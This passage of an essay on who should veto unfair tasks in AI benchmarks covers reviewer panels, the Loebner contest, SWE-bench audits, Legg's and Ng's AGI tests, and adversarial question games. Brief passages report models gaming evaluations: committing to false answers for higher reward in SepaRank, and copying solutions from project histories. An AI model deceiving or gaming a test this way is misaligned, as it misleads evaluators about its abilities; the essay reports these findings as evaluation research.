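A panel of expert reviewers needs a rule for combining their verdicts. Suppose each of three reviewers catches 70% of faulty tasks and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, and their mistakes are independent. If one objection is enough for a veto, a faulty task gets through only when all three miss it, which happens with probability 0.3³, or 2.7%. A sound task gets through only when nobody flags it, which happens with probability 0.9³, or about 73%, so the panel rejects about 27% of sound tasks.

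Under a majority rule, the panel catches 78% of the faulty tasks (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³) and vetoes 3% of the sound ones (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). The last column of the table applies each rule to the earlier example, in which 5% of proposed tasks are faulty and the system solves 95% of the sound ones.

| Rule for a veto | Faulty tasks caught | Sound tasks lost | Faulty share of the system's failures |
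|---|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer decides | 70% | 10% | 26% |
| Any one of three objects | 97% | 27% | 4% |
| At least two of three object | 78% | 3% | 19% |
| All three object | 34% | 0.1% | 41% |

A test-maker with thousands of candidate tasks, many of them bad, has good reason to reject any task that even one reviewer objects to. If 56% of the tasks are faulty, as the rough estimate for SWE-bench suggests, 22% of the tasks approved by majority vote would be faulty, compared with fewer than 5% under the single-objection rule. But that rule also rejects a quarter of the sound tasks, a loss that is harder to accept for an evaluator who has written twenty tasks by hand.

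SWE-bench Verified used the single-objector rule, yet at least 16% of its tasks were faulty. The reviewers may have been less accurate than the example assumes. On the figures above, the panel missed about 7% to 9% of the faulty tasks, roughly what three independent reviewers would miss if each caught 55% to 60%. The reviewers may instead have tended to miss the same tasks. The totals alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

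Shared blind spots can greatly weaken a single-objector rule. Suppose that 20% of faulty tasks have faults that no reviewer can see, and that each reviewer catches 87.5% of the rest. Each still catches 70% overall, so a check on individual reviewers would show nothing unusual. But the panel now catches 80% of faulty tasks instead of 97%, and the share of the system's failures that are on faulty tasks rises from 4% to 23%. Adding more reviewers of the same kind would hardly help, because they would all miss the same 20%. Under a majority rule, the panel's catch rate falls only from 78% to 77%, because it was already missing about a fifth of the faulty tasks.

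Reviewers can share false alarms too. If all three are suspicious of the same unusual but fair tasks, a single-objector rule rejects fewer than 27% of the sound tasks, while a majority rule rejects more than 3%. If the reviewers always agree, three do no better than one, and every rule catches 70% of faulty tasks and rejects 10% of sound ones.

Reviewers may make the same mistakes because they often have similar training and follow the same instructions. If they all read the official solution first, they may all fail to think of another. If they all stop after five minutes, none will find an error that takes an hour to uncover. A test-maker can reduce these shared mistakes by giving reviewers different jobs. One could solve the task without seeing the official answer, while another looks for a correct answer that the grading would reject.

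Counting votes also leaves out the reviewers' reasons. When one reviewer of a question in Humanity's Last Exam knew the decisive old paper and the others did not, a majority could have outvoted the only person with the evidence. A lone objector may be right for this reason, or may have misunderstood the task. The organisers' figures for biology, chemistry and health suggest that both happen. At least one reviewer objected to 25% of the questions, and more than a quarter of those no longer counted as disputed after several experts had considered the objections and the authors had replied.

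OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified also kept objections separate from the final decision. When any engineer reported a fault, another team checked it. A check like this is necessary with six reviewers per task. If each reviewer independently flagged 10% of sound tasks by mistake, 47% of sound tasks would draw at least one objection.

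## Who holds the veto and what it costs the evaluator

Referees can damage a test even when they apply its rules correctly, if the rules protect the wrong thing. This happened at the first Loebner Prize contest, held at the Computer Museum in Boston on 8 November 1991. Its organisers billed it as the first real Turing test and appointed referees to restrict the questions. Hugh Loebner, a theatre equipment manufacturer, had founded the prize, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett chaired the committee that designed the contest. One of the referees, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber, later criticised the contest in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994). He explains that the committee knew no program of the time could survive free questioning and wanted to give the programs a reasonable chance.

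Ten judges were recruited through a newspaper advertisement and screened to exclude experts in computer science. Each judge exchanged typed messages with eight terminals for about seven minutes each. Six terminals ran programs and two had people behind them. The committee had planned for four people and 15 minutes per terminal, but the rented computers failed. Each judge ranked the terminals from least to most human and drew a line between those they thought were programs and those they thought were people. The program with the best average rank won $1,500.

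The judges had to keep to each terminal's single topic, such as burgundy wines or women's clothing. They also had to avoid "trickery or guile" and respond as they would to another person. Seven referees oversaw these rules: two philosophers, two lawyers, a radiologist, an engineer and Shieber.

The referees met the committee the night before to agree on what the rules meant. Somebody suggested asking whether a person might say the same thing to a stranger in the next seat on an aeroplane. "Are there any zoos in Washington?" passes this test, but "Is Washington bigger than a breadbasket?" does not. A question about marmosets in Washington sounds odd, but one about marmosets in the Washington zoo sounds natural. Even so, one referee thought such questions strayed from the topic of the city. During the contest, a judge asked the Shakespeare terminal why people called Mario Cuomo, then governor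 of New York, "Hamlet on the Hudson", and the referees worried whether this was still a question about Shakespeare.

### Questions that embarrass the machine

The winner was a program by Joseph Weintraub whose topic was "whimsical conversation". It often repeated a judge's words with the pronouns swapped and a stock phrase attached, yet five of the ten judges took it for a person. At the press conference, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have identified it as a program. Weintraub said he would type gibberish and see whether the program later repeated it. The referees had discussed that technique the night before, and it broke the rule against trickery. His second suggestion, to ask the same question several times, also broke that rule.

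Neither technique requires anything people cannot do. Someone who receives a row of random letters will ask what it means, and someone who hears the same question four times will complain. Riedl's clause would allow both techniques because it concerns only what people cannot do. The Loebner rule excluded them, although they would have exposed the program's main weakness.

One way to tell a fair veto from a protective one is to check whether the referee's reason concerns people or the machine. A referee can fairly remove a task from a human-parity test because people could not do it, but not because the machine would look foolish, since the test is meant to find where the machine does worse than people.

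Some rules that protect the machine are still reasonable. According to *Human-Computer Conversation*, later Loebner contests controlled typing speed so that programs would not give themselves away by typing too fast. Hiding a program's fast typing does not conceal any weakness. Imitation tests need rules like this because too much ability also gives a machine away. In *'Chatterbots' Fail to Fool the Judges*, a newspaper report on the 2001 contest, de Aenlle (2001) joked that a nearly unsolvable problem identifies the computer at once, because the computer solves it while the human gives up. In a test of ability, solving the problem would count in the machine's favour.

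The committee did not need to restrict the questions to get a result, because judges can rank programs even when they recognise all of them as programs. The 1995 contest still produced a winner, again Weintraub's program, although its organisers let the judges discuss anything, ask trick questions and type gibberish. Hutchens (1996) reports in *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* that the programs did considerably worse than in earlier years. The drop cannot be attributed entirely to the new rules, because the 1995 judges came from the computer industry and probably knew which tricks to try.

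The number of times a referee intervenes badly understates how much such a rule limits a test. In 1991 the referees had almost nothing to do, because the judges followed the rule and didn't ask the most revealing questions. Evaluators don't propose what they know the referee will reject, so a test may lose a great deal even if the referee vetoes nothing.

Developers can also design around the rules. Weintraub chose a topic that let nonsense count as whimsy, and Shieber thought Weintraub deserved to win for finding the loophole. At the third contest, in December 1993, referees again walked around the room to keep the judges on topic. When a judge asked the terminal for "bad marriage" how many times it had been married, it replied that the rules did not allow it to reveal anything personal. The transcript in Education Week's *Focus on Technology* (1993) identifies that terminal as a program,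 which came second among the programs. Dennett had warned in 1985, as Shieber points out, that restricting the judges' questions often leads to "drastic overestimation" of what computer systems can do.

### Expecting too little or too much of people

The person at the Shakespeare terminal in 1991 was Cynthia Clay, who knew the subject well. By Shieber's count, three judges took her for a computer, while the organiser counted two. At least one judge did so because he or she thought no human would know that much about Shakespeare.

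This mistake could help a program. The judges knew that at least two terminals had people behind them, and the equipment failure had left exactly two such terminals. A judge who classed Clay as a machine therefore had to class some program as human to follow the instructions.

Judges can underestimate people in other ways too. In 1993, five of the eight judges mistook one person for a program. The person had given contradictory opinions about abortion and, when challenged, explained, "I love a good argument."

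A referee with such low expectations would veto tasks that people can do, while one with high expectations would allow tasks that they can't. Suppose an evaluator proposes ten tasks, and 95% of adults can do the easiest, 85% the next, and so on down to 5%. If a task counts as feasible when at least half of adults can do it, an accurate referee allows five. A referee who underestimates every success rate by 30 points allows two, and one who overestimates them by 30 points allows eight. The table gives the scores of a weak system that can do only the two easiest tasks and of one that can do exactly the five feasible ones.

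| Referee | Tasks allowed | Weak system | System that can do all feasible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects too little of people | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Accurate | 5 | 40% | 100% |
| Expects too much of people | 8 | 25% | 63% |

If the referee expects too little, the test becomes too easy to distinguish the systems. A referee who expects too much still lets the test rank them correctly, but makes a system that can do everything most people can do appear to fail more than a third of the time. An evaluator who only wants to compare systems is therefore better off with a referee who expects too much, though either referee gives a wrong answer about whether a system matches human ability.

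Which mistake a referee makes probably depends on how well they know the subject, so the same referee could be too strict about poetry and too lenient about physics. Experts tend to expect too much of beginners. The judges who misclassified Clay, by contrast, were members of the public and may never have met anyone who knew Shakespeare as well as she did.

### When a veto is worth its cost

The case for limiting the referee's power runs as follows:

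1. A free search finds failures that fixed lists miss.
2. Some of those failures are meaningless, because the task was infeasible or defective.
3. A referee removes some of these tasks, and some good ones with them.
4. So a veto helps only when it removes more noise than evidence.

Good evidence supports the claim about free search. Inference problems written to fool models exposed weaknesses that the standard collections had missed, and the Loebner programs did worse once judges could ask anything.

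Meaningless failures are common even on fixed lists. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that 42% to 48% of the errors the five most accurate models made on image-recognition benchmarks were on images flagged as mislabelled. Some flags may be mistaken, and a model can misread an image that also has a wrong label, so not all of these errors are excusable. The share of meaningless failures in an adversarial test will depend on the evaluator, but it is unlikely to be negligible when the system is strong.

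Perhaps a quarter of the tasks that referees removed in the 2024 review of SWE-bench were sound. Referees can also object because their own tools are faulty. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes software for checking benchmarks that could read only 44% of one model's answers and counted the rest as wrong. Changing the format of the questions changed how many answers the software could read, which looked like a change in the model's behaviour. The researchers introduced another bug while repairing the software. A referee who had trusted the first results might have vetoed a benchmark because of a fault in the audit.

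The premises hold, but the conclusion needs more care because it matters which sound tasks the referee removes, as well as how many. Suppose an evaluator proposes 100 tasks, of which 20 are impossible, and the system solves 60 of the 80 sound ones, or 75%. Without a referee, it scores 60%. If a referee removes 15 of the impossible tasks and eight sound ones chosen at random, the score is about 70%. If the eight are instead all of one kind that the system always fails, such as noticing a repeated question, the score is 78%.

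That last score is closer to the true 75% than the others, but only because two errors partly cancel. The five remaining impossible tasks lower the score, and the missing failures raise it. The test report would also not show that the system cannot notice a repeated question. Random wrongful vetoes make the score somewhat less precise. Adding more tasks can fix that, but it won't reveal a weakness if the referee always removes the tasks that would show it.

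A referee's veto must meet two conditions. It must remove a larger share of the faulty tasks than of the sound ones, because removing 30% of each only shortens the test. Wrongful vetoes must also not fall mainly on one kind of task that the system fails. The ban on trickery in the Loebner contest violated the second condition, and hardly any of what it removed was noise.

### Choosing the referee and the procedure

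A referee can be an expert in the task, in human ability or in AI. Riedl chose an expert in the task, the kind most likely to notice that two requirements conflict or that somebody has already done what looks impossible. An expert in human ability, such as a psychologist who designs tests, is better able to find out how many people can do a task, but may not notice that a request for a fugue contradicts itself. Some tasks, such as ordinary conversation, have no obvious experts. That may be why the Loebner committee turned to lawyers and philosophers, who are at least used to arguing about what a rule means.

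An expert in AI has the least relevant knowledge for judging whether people can do a task, but knows exactly which tasks the system will fail. This makes it more tempting to veto those tasks to protect the system. The AI expert can still check that the system's tools work and that the grading software reads its answers correctly. A sensible division would let the task expert veto contradictory tasks, use trials with people to settle questions of difficulty, and limit the AI expert to advising on technical conditions.

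If the referee rules before the system answers, the result cannot influence the ruling, but somebody has to check every task. Ruling afterwards saves work, because only the failures need checking, and the system's answer may reveal an unnoticed fault in the task. But the referee knows the system failed and may look harder for excuses. The organiser can reduce this bias by hiding the system's answers at first and mixing in some tasks that it passed. The referee then makes an initial ruling without knowing the result, and looks at the answers only to check for faults in the grading.

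Written reasons make it possible to detect a biased referee. The referee should state which requirement people cannot meet and give the evidence, such as a calculation or the results of a trial. If the referee can only write that the task is "unnatural" or "a trick", they may be using the veto to protect the machine. Comparing reasons also reveals patterns. Ten vetoes of questions about memory are much more worrying than ten vetoes of unrelated contradictions.

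The evaluator should be able to appeal with new evidence. If the referee ruled that a task is impossible, one person completing it under test conditions is enough to overturn the ruling. If the referee ruled that most people would fail, the evaluator needs a larger trial. The referee should not hear the appeal alone, since people are often reluctant to admit their own mistakes.

The evaluator loses less from a veto if the rules allow a replacement task, but repairs often introduce new problems. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models rewrote questions from the benchmark TruthfulQA to remove writing flaws. The share of questions with at least two flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but 56% to 68% of the rewritten questions had new flaws. Most writing flaws are less serious than an impossible task, and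 a human evaluator might do better than the models, but the referee should still read each replacement before approving it.

An evaluator can leave some disputes unresolved, as Zhai and colleagues did with some questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Reporting scores with and without the disputed tasks then lets readers see how much the result depends on the referee. If a system passes 70 of 100 tasks and ten of its failures are in dispute, its score is 70% with those tasks and 78% without them.

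The procedure also needs a default for cases where nobody has good evidence. Few unfair tasks will get through if the evaluator must prove that each task is feasible, but unusual tasks become harder to propose. If the objector must instead prove that a task is infeasible, the evaluator can search more freely, but many unfair tasks will survive because proofs of impossibility are rare outside logic and arithmetic.

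For a human-parity test, the burden of proof should start with the evaluator. Saying that a system fails at what people can do is a claim about people as well as the system, and the evaluator should have evidence for both. A small trial with people, or one documented success if the task is long, could then shift the burden to the objector.

### Developers who audit their own failures

Vetoes can change the outcome of a comparison, so they matter to anyone with a stake in it. One analysis cited in *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* found that filtering out badly written questions changed the ranking of models more than removing questions at random did. The remaining questions may also have differed in content and difficulty, so the flaws may not fully explain the change. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites a similar result for systems that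 turn questions into database queries, where correcting the questions and reference answers could change which method came out ahead.

A developer has a reason to question the tasks its own model fails. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, it examined only the tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently. Removing such tasks from the test tends to raise the model's score whether or not the objections to them are correct, so the increase is not evidence that the vetoes were justified. For example, if a system passes 400 of 500 tasks and a referee removes 20 of its 100 failures at random, its score rises from 80% to about 83%.

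Medical researchers know this problem from evaluating laboratory tests. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* warns of verification bias, which can arise when researchers establish the truth for only some patients, and gives "discrepant testing" as an example. In that procedure, a laboratory compares a new test with an established one and rechecks only the samples on which they disagree. The recheck can turn an apparent error by the new test into a success, but it cannot reveal cases in which both tests were wrong, so the new test tends to look better than it is.

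An audit of failures has the same structure. Suppose 40 of the system's 100 failures were sound answers and 40 of its 400 passes were bad ones. If an auditor corrects only the failures, the score rises from 80% to 88%. Correcting the passes as well returns it to 80%.

Wrongly passed answers are more than a minor concern on SWE-bench Verified. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that the software's maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written repairs that passed the tests, even after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The repairs came from systems of mid-2024 to late 2025, which, unlike a human programmer, had no chance to revise their work after feedback. Maintainers may also reject a working repair because it is badly written, so the rejection rate is not the share of passes that were incorrect. Still, an audit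 of only the failed answers would find none of these problems.

It would also miss copied answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the independent tester Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings before OpenAI audited the benchmark, because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

OpenAI has a good reply to the suspicion that it invented excuses for its model. A second team rechecked every fault the engineers reported, and the company published examples with the relevant code, which any programmer can check. It also reported that answers had leaked to its own model. Finally, it stopped using the benchmark instead of deleting the faulty tasks and announcing a higher score.

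This reply makes it likely that the reported faults are real, but it does not remove the bias in how the tasks were selected. Engineers can be right about every task they see and still produce a one-sided result if nobody shows them the tasks the model passed. OpenAI did better with SWE-Bench Pro, where it screened every public task and also looked for tests that were too lenient. But it trained the engineers on its own list of possible faults, and an outside team might have looked for others.

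An auditor with no stake in the result could review a random sample of passes and failures. Evaluators could also use many models' answers to choose which tasks to check. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical method from school examinations that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together. If weaker models give the official answer to a question and stronger ones don't, a person should check it. The list of questions to check then doesn't depend on a single developer's failures, though it would still miss questions that every model passes for the wrong reason.

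Evaluators and contest organisers, like developers, have an interest in the rulings. An evaluator who wants dramatic failures would like fewer vetoes, and organisers may want a close contest, as the Loebner committee did. The developer and the evaluator could agree on a referee before testing begins and pay the referee the same fee whatever the result.

### Who would rule on "typically"

A test proposed by Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, would depend heavily on these rulings. He calls a system "minimal AGI" if it can do at least the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do. The test, which he describes in the Google DeepMind podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025), has two phases. The system first attempts a large set of tasks on which typical human performance is already known, and must at least match that performance on every task. A team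 of people then gets "a month or two", with permission to look inside the system, and the system fails if they find even one cognitive task that "we believe people can typically do" and it cannot.

Legg described an earlier version of the test to Patel in a 2023 podcast interview, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. In that version, the team was to look for things that "people can clearly, typically do" but the machine cannot. Neither version has a referee. The first phase measures what people can do, but the second relies on what "we believe", and Legg does not say who "we" are. If he means the search team, the people looking for failures also decide which ones count. If he means the developer, the party that wants the system to pass can dismiss whatever the team finds.

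Referees could also rule differently depending on how they read "typically". Elsewhere in the 2025 interview, Legg mentions basic things that "we'd expect almost anybody to be able to do", and failures that would be surprising in a person. "Almost anybody" suggests a success rate of perhaps 95%, whereas "typically" could mean little more than half. A task that 70% of adults can do would count only under the looser reading. In a 2023 post, which Marcus quotes, Legg asked for better than typical human performance on "virtually all" such tasks. That wording allows a few failures, but the 2025 test does not.

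Marcus thinks the standard is too low. He argues that nobody would buy a calculator that was merely better than the average person, and that an artificial general intelligence should not make mistakes in arithmetic with long numbers. Legg's post had suggested that critics were now setting a bar most humans would not pass. A referee cannot settle this disagreement. Under Legg's definition, the referee should veto a request to mentally multiply two twelve-digit numbers, because most people cannot do it. Marcus wants the machine to do it anyway, because he is making a different claim about how reliable such a system should be.

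Since one failure decides the result, even a careful referee might not be accurate enough. Suppose a system really can do everything people typically do, and after two months of searching, a team submits 20 tasks that the system supposedly fails, all of them infeasible or defective. A referee who has a 95% chance of catching each bad task has only a 36% chance of catching all 20, so the system would probably fail the test unfairly. With a 99% catch rate, the chance of an unfair result is still about 18%. Conversely, if the team finds only one genuine weakness and the referee wrongly vetoes 10% of sound tasks, the system has a 10% chance of passing when it should fail.

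Legg could avoid much of this by using the standard of his first phase in the second. Before a task counted, the referee would give it to a sample of people who did not know the system had failed it. The organisers would set the required success rate in advance, and the referee would choose the participants and make sure they worked under the same conditions as the system. Only the tasks the team submitted would need a trial, so the extra work should be modest compared with months of expert searching.

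Trials would be hardest to arrange for one of the weaknesses that Legg mentions. In 2025 he said that AI systems were not very good at learning new skills over an extended period, as people do when they start a job. Testing whether people can typically learn a job in three months would take three months, possibly longer than the search itself. A referee could instead use employers' records of how many new staff reach the required standard in that time, but these would overstate what a typical adult can do because employers select the people they hire.

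## Ways to keep tasks fair without a veto

A referee stops unfair tasks by inspecting them. Test designers can also change the rules so that the evaluator gains nothing from setting an unfair task. They can give the same task to a person, pay evaluators only for fair tasks, discount unfair tasks in the score, or require somebody to solve each task first.

### A person takes the same test

In early 2026, the computer scientist Andrew Ng proposed a test of this kind, the "Turing-AGI Test", in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*. The subject, either an AI system or a skilled professional, works on a computer with internet access, a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work and does not reveal the plan beforehand. In Ng's example, the subject trains as a call centre operator and then takes calls, with feedback along the way. The AI system passes if it does the work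 as well as a skilled human.

If the judge asks for something impossible, the professional fails too, so the system looks no worse by comparison, and nobody has to predict what people can do. But the pass mark, read literally, only requires the system to do as well as a skilled human, so it would pass an impossible task when both fail equally badly. The organisers would have to discard any task on which both fail completely.

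Organisers would also have to choose the professional, and that choice determines the reference group. A request for a fugue will look fair if the professional is a composer but absurd if the professional is an accountant. Ng writes that it would be "a good thing" if every system fell short, because this would deflate the hype about artificial general intelligence. An organiser who shares that hope has a reason to pick exceptional professionals.

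Luck matters as well, since Ng does not say how many tasks or people a test needs. Suppose the system and the professional each complete 80% of the tasks, independently of each other. On any one task, there is a 16% chance that the person succeeds and the system fails. If the system had to do at least as well as the person on each of ten tasks, it would fail the test about 83% of the time, even though the two are equally good. Comparing their success rates over many tasks would be fairer, but even ten three-day tasks take a professional 30 working days. Ng proposes the test in a letter and reports no trial of it.

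Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus have used a stricter version of Turing's game, the "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, to define a milestone for AI. The test lasts at least two hours. The judges and the human participants all have an expert understanding of current AI and how it fails, and all try to make the machine lose. The machine passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants.

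Using experts as the human participants is a sensible response to the Loebner contest, where judges mistook real people for programs. Experts know what current systems do badly and can show that they themselves do it well. As in Turing's game, an impossible question doesn't help judges tell people from programs, because the people can't answer it either.

This approach is vulnerable to collusion because judges and participants now want the same result. They could agree on a password beforehand, and a judge could then ask for it. Every human would pass and the machine would fail, though the question has nothing to do with ability. Under the Metaculus definition, the site's administrators can exclude tests that involved cheating, so somebody outside the test still has to make a ruling.

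### Paying evaluators for fair tasks

Organisers cannot hire a professional for days when a test has thousands of small tasks. But they often pay the evaluators of such tests, and can tie that pay to fairness. Bitton, Bitton-Guetta and colleagues did this in *WinoGAViL*, a 2022 online game similar to the card game Codenames.

A player called the spymaster sees between 5 and 12 pictures, types a one-word cue and marks the two to five pictures that go with it. An AI model gets the cue and the number of pictures to find, then chooses. Three other people then try the same puzzle. Each solver's score is the number of pictures that both the solver and the spymaster chose, divided by the number that either of them chose. In one game, the cue was "pogonophile", a lover of beards, and the spymaster marked three pictures. The model found one of them and chose two wrong ones, so it scored one out of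 five, or 20%, and the spymaster got 80 points for fooling the AI.

Those points earned a bonus only if the three people averaged at least 80%. The bonus was then 3 cents for at least 50 points, 7 cents for at least 60, 18 cents for at least 67 and 27 cents for at least 80. The table applies this rule to some possible results for a cue with three pictures.

| Cue | Model's score | People's scores | People's average | Bonus |
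|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard for the model, clear to people | 20% | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% | 27 cents |
| The same, but one person picks a wrong picture | 20% | 100%, 100%, 50% | 83% | 27 cents |
| The same, but one person picks two wrong pictures | 20% | 100%, 100%, 20% | 73% | None |
| Means something only to the spymaster | 0% | 20%, 20%, 0% | 13% | None |
| Obvious to everyone | 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% | None |

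A cue based on a private joke earns nothing, even though it fools the model completely. The rule also punishes bad luck, since one confused person out of three can cancel the bonus for a good cue.

The payment rule gave the spymasters a reason to make fair puzzles, but only about 60% of their 5,982 puzzles reached the 80% standard. Bitton and colleagues dropped the others from the benchmark, so the rule reduced the need for a filter without replacing it. People who had taken no part in the game scored 90% to 92% on a sample of the puzzles that were kept, while none of the models of the time scored above 55%. The budget for all the human work was $2,000, or about 56 cents for each puzzle in the final set.

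The bonus also changed what people wrote. One spymaster admitted to sometimes giving up on a good cue and using a word such as "human" or "male", which the model nearly always got wrong and people found easy. Such cues are fair, but a benchmark full of them repeatedly tests the same weakness in the model. The method also depends on solvers who can do the task in a minute or two. For a research-level chemistry question, the organisers would need three chemists, and a bonus of 27 cents would be too small to motivate them or the evaluator.

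A reward rule can work without human solvers if it has some other sign that a question is fair. *How to Measure Intelligence Beyond Human Scale* (Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses the spread of the solvers' answers. In its game, SepaRank, an AI model asks a yes-or-no question and commits to an answer. Several other models then state how probable they think each answer is. These solvers score higher the more probability they give to the committed answer, and the model that asked scores higher the further apart their probabilities are. A yes-or-no version of "What number am I thinking of?" should therefore bring the asker very little reward, because every sensible solver will report the same odds.

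Their trial with 11 models also showed that the rule gave large rewards for dishonest questions, although it gave none for unanswerable ones. When the questions were about short computer programs, models that committed to a false answer earned 2.4 times as much as honest ones. This may be because some solvers worked out what the program does while others expected a lie, and their disagreement counted as spread. GPT-5.5 had the best overall score and was the least honest about its answers.

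### Discounting unfair tasks in the score

Organisers can also let doubtful tasks into the test and reduce their weight afterwards. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, created a formula for this called AdvScore. For a single question it is

AdvScore = *μ* / (1 + *δ*) × (1 + *κ*).

Here *μ* is the chance that a skilled person answers correctly minus the chance that a skilled model does, where "skilled" means above the average of one's own group. The penalty *δ* measures how much the chance of a correct answer varies among experts, who are people at least one standard deviation above the human average. Sung and colleagues take this variation as a sign that the question is ambiguous. The bonus *κ* lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the question distinguishes well between strong and weak participants. Sung and colleagues estimate the chances with item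 response theory, a statistical method borrowed from school examinations.

For example, skilled people might answer a question correctly 80% of the time and skilled models 50% of the time, with a *κ* of 0.9. If all the experts have the same chance of success, the score is 0.3 × 1.9, or 0.57. If their chances differ from the experts' mean by 0.25 on average, the score falls to 0.46. An impossible question scores zero whatever the *κ* or the variation among experts, because people and models both always fail and the difference between their success rates is zero.

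Sung and colleagues used the formula to compare four sets of questions. AdvQA, their own set, and TrickMe, an older one, contain trivia questions that people wrote to fool models. FM2 contains statements to judge true or false, and Bamboogle contains general-knowledge questions that take two steps to answer.

| Collection | AdvScore | Gap *μ* | Penalty *δ* | Bonus *κ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
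| TrickMe | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| FM2 | −0.07 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Bamboogle | −0.21 | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 |

The negative scores mean that models did better than people on FM2 and Bamboogle, although both were designed to be hard for models. All the models in the comparison date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. But they do show how quickly a collection can become outdated. TrickMe had the highest score of the four with 2020 models, but its score fell sharply over the next four years, and by 2024 AdvQA was well ahead.

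Even at its largest, the penalty removes only a third of a question's score. This happens when *δ* reaches its maximum of 0.5, with half of the experts certain to succeed and the other half certain to fail. In AdvQA the average penalty removes about 7%.

*δ* also does not measure ambiguity directly. In the statistical model behind it, an expert's chance of answering correctly depends only on the expert's skill and the question. A clear but very hard question that only the best experts can answer produces a wide spread of chances and so a large penalty. If a question is so ambiguous that everybody has a 50% chance, there is no spread and no penalty, and the score is close to zero only because the gap *μ* has vanished. On questions that favour models, the gap is negative, so the penalty raises the score towards zero by dividing the gap by a larger number.

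AdvQA itself relied heavily on human vetoes. Five experienced trivia writers produced 399 questions, competing for prizes of $500, $250 and $100 that depended on AdvScore. An expert editor then reviewed the questions, and teams of trivia experts flagged more problem questions while answering them in a live competition. Any question that an editor or player found ambiguous or unnatural could be removed, and fewer than half, 182, remained when Sung and colleagues calculated the collection's score.

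A formula of this kind also needs data before it can discount anything. The AdvQA scores rest on 1,839 answers from 172 people, about ten for each question in the final set. Collecting that many answers is reasonable for a benchmark that many laboratories will use for years, but it doesn't help an evaluator who has just thought of a new task and wants to know whether the system's failure on it counts.

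### Somebody must solve the task first

The oldest of these rules comes from the mathematical duels of Renaissance Italy, where a problem could be as hard as its author liked, provided that it was well defined and the author could solve it. In 1535 Niccolò Tartaglia and Antonio Maria Fior each deposited thirty problems with a notary, and the winner would be whoever solved more of the other's set within fifty days. Tartaglia won by solving all thirty of Fior's problems, while Fior solved none.

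Henniger and Poesia (2026), in *The Token Games*, apply the same condition to language models. One model sets a puzzle by writing a short program that accepts or rejects any proposed solution, and it must supply a solution of its own. If the program rejects that solution, the opponent gets the point. If the program accepts it, the setter gets the point when the opponent fails to solve the puzzle, and nobody scores when the opponent succeeds. A computer runs the program, so no judge is needed.

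Across 918 duels between 18 models, the setter's own solution failed in 28.2% of proposals, and in 51.2% of those by Gemini 3 Flash Preview. If setters had scored whenever the opponent failed, even when their own solution failed too, many of these puzzles would have earned them a point.

A setter can know the solution to a task that it could not have solved itself. Han and colleagues give the example of factorising a large number. The setter can easily multiply two large primes and ask for the factors, but anyone who did not start with the primes may be unable to find them. The best setters in the duels often used problems of this kind. About 48% of GPT-5.4's puzzles involved hashing, which scrambles data in a way that is hard to reverse, and about 51% of GPT-5.5's involved cryptography. Many were still fair, because three models that Henniger and Poesia used to gauge difficulty solved cryptography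 puzzles 45% of the time.

Henniger and Poesia also had a good way to look for trapdoors. They made each setter try to solve its own puzzle again without its notes. Opponents alone solved about 77% of the puzzles that had a working solution, and counting the setters' second attempts raised this to 95%. So the setters failed on roughly one in five of the puzzles that their opponents had failed to solve. Henniger and Poesia attribute this to real difficulty, which is plausible, but a trapdoor would produce the same result.

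Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *MathDuels*, treat a setter's mistake more leniently. Nineteen models each wrote 30 mathematics problems with answers and tried to solve everyone else's. A separate AI verifier examined a problem only if at least one solver had got it wrong, and it threw out 11 of the 570 as badly posed. If a problem was sound but its setter had the wrong answer, the problem stayed in with a corrected answer. The setter's credit was then capped at the average difficulty of its correctly answered problems. If that average was 1,400, the setter got at most 1,400 for a problem it had answered wrongly, even if the problem itself was rated 1,900.

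This keeps good problems that a strict rule would lose, and the verifier saves time by skipping problems that every contestant solved. Xu and colleagues made a more questionable choice in using GPT-5.4 as the verifier, because it was also a contestant and finished with the best solving score. They tested that choice separately, but few human contests would let the strongest player rule on disputed problems.

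A solution by someone who did not write the task is better protection against reliance on information only the setter has than the setter's own solution. Organisers of programming contests commonly ask someone other than the setter to solve a problem from its written statement alone. *Adversarial NLI* used a similar check for inference problems by having a second person classify each example. This check takes little work but lets some bad examples through. There are three possible labels, so a person who guesses at a hopelessly unclear example will agree with the writer one time in three.

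Benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, often rely on a reference solution written by someone who knew more than the agent will. Such a solution proves that the grading accepts one answer, but not that someone with only the instructions could produce an acceptable one. Every task in SWE-Bench Pro had a reference solution, the programmers' original repair, yet many of the tasks were broken. A test-solver given only the instructions for the pylint task in SWE-bench Verified would probably have drawn the right diagrams, failed the tests and complained.

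Even an honest and independent solution proves only that somebody can do the task. Fior's thirty problems all required solving cubic equations, and Tartaglia could solve them because he had found a general method before anyone had published one. The duel's rules allowed these problems, but a referee should veto them in a test of parity with average adults, or even with most mathematicians of 1535.

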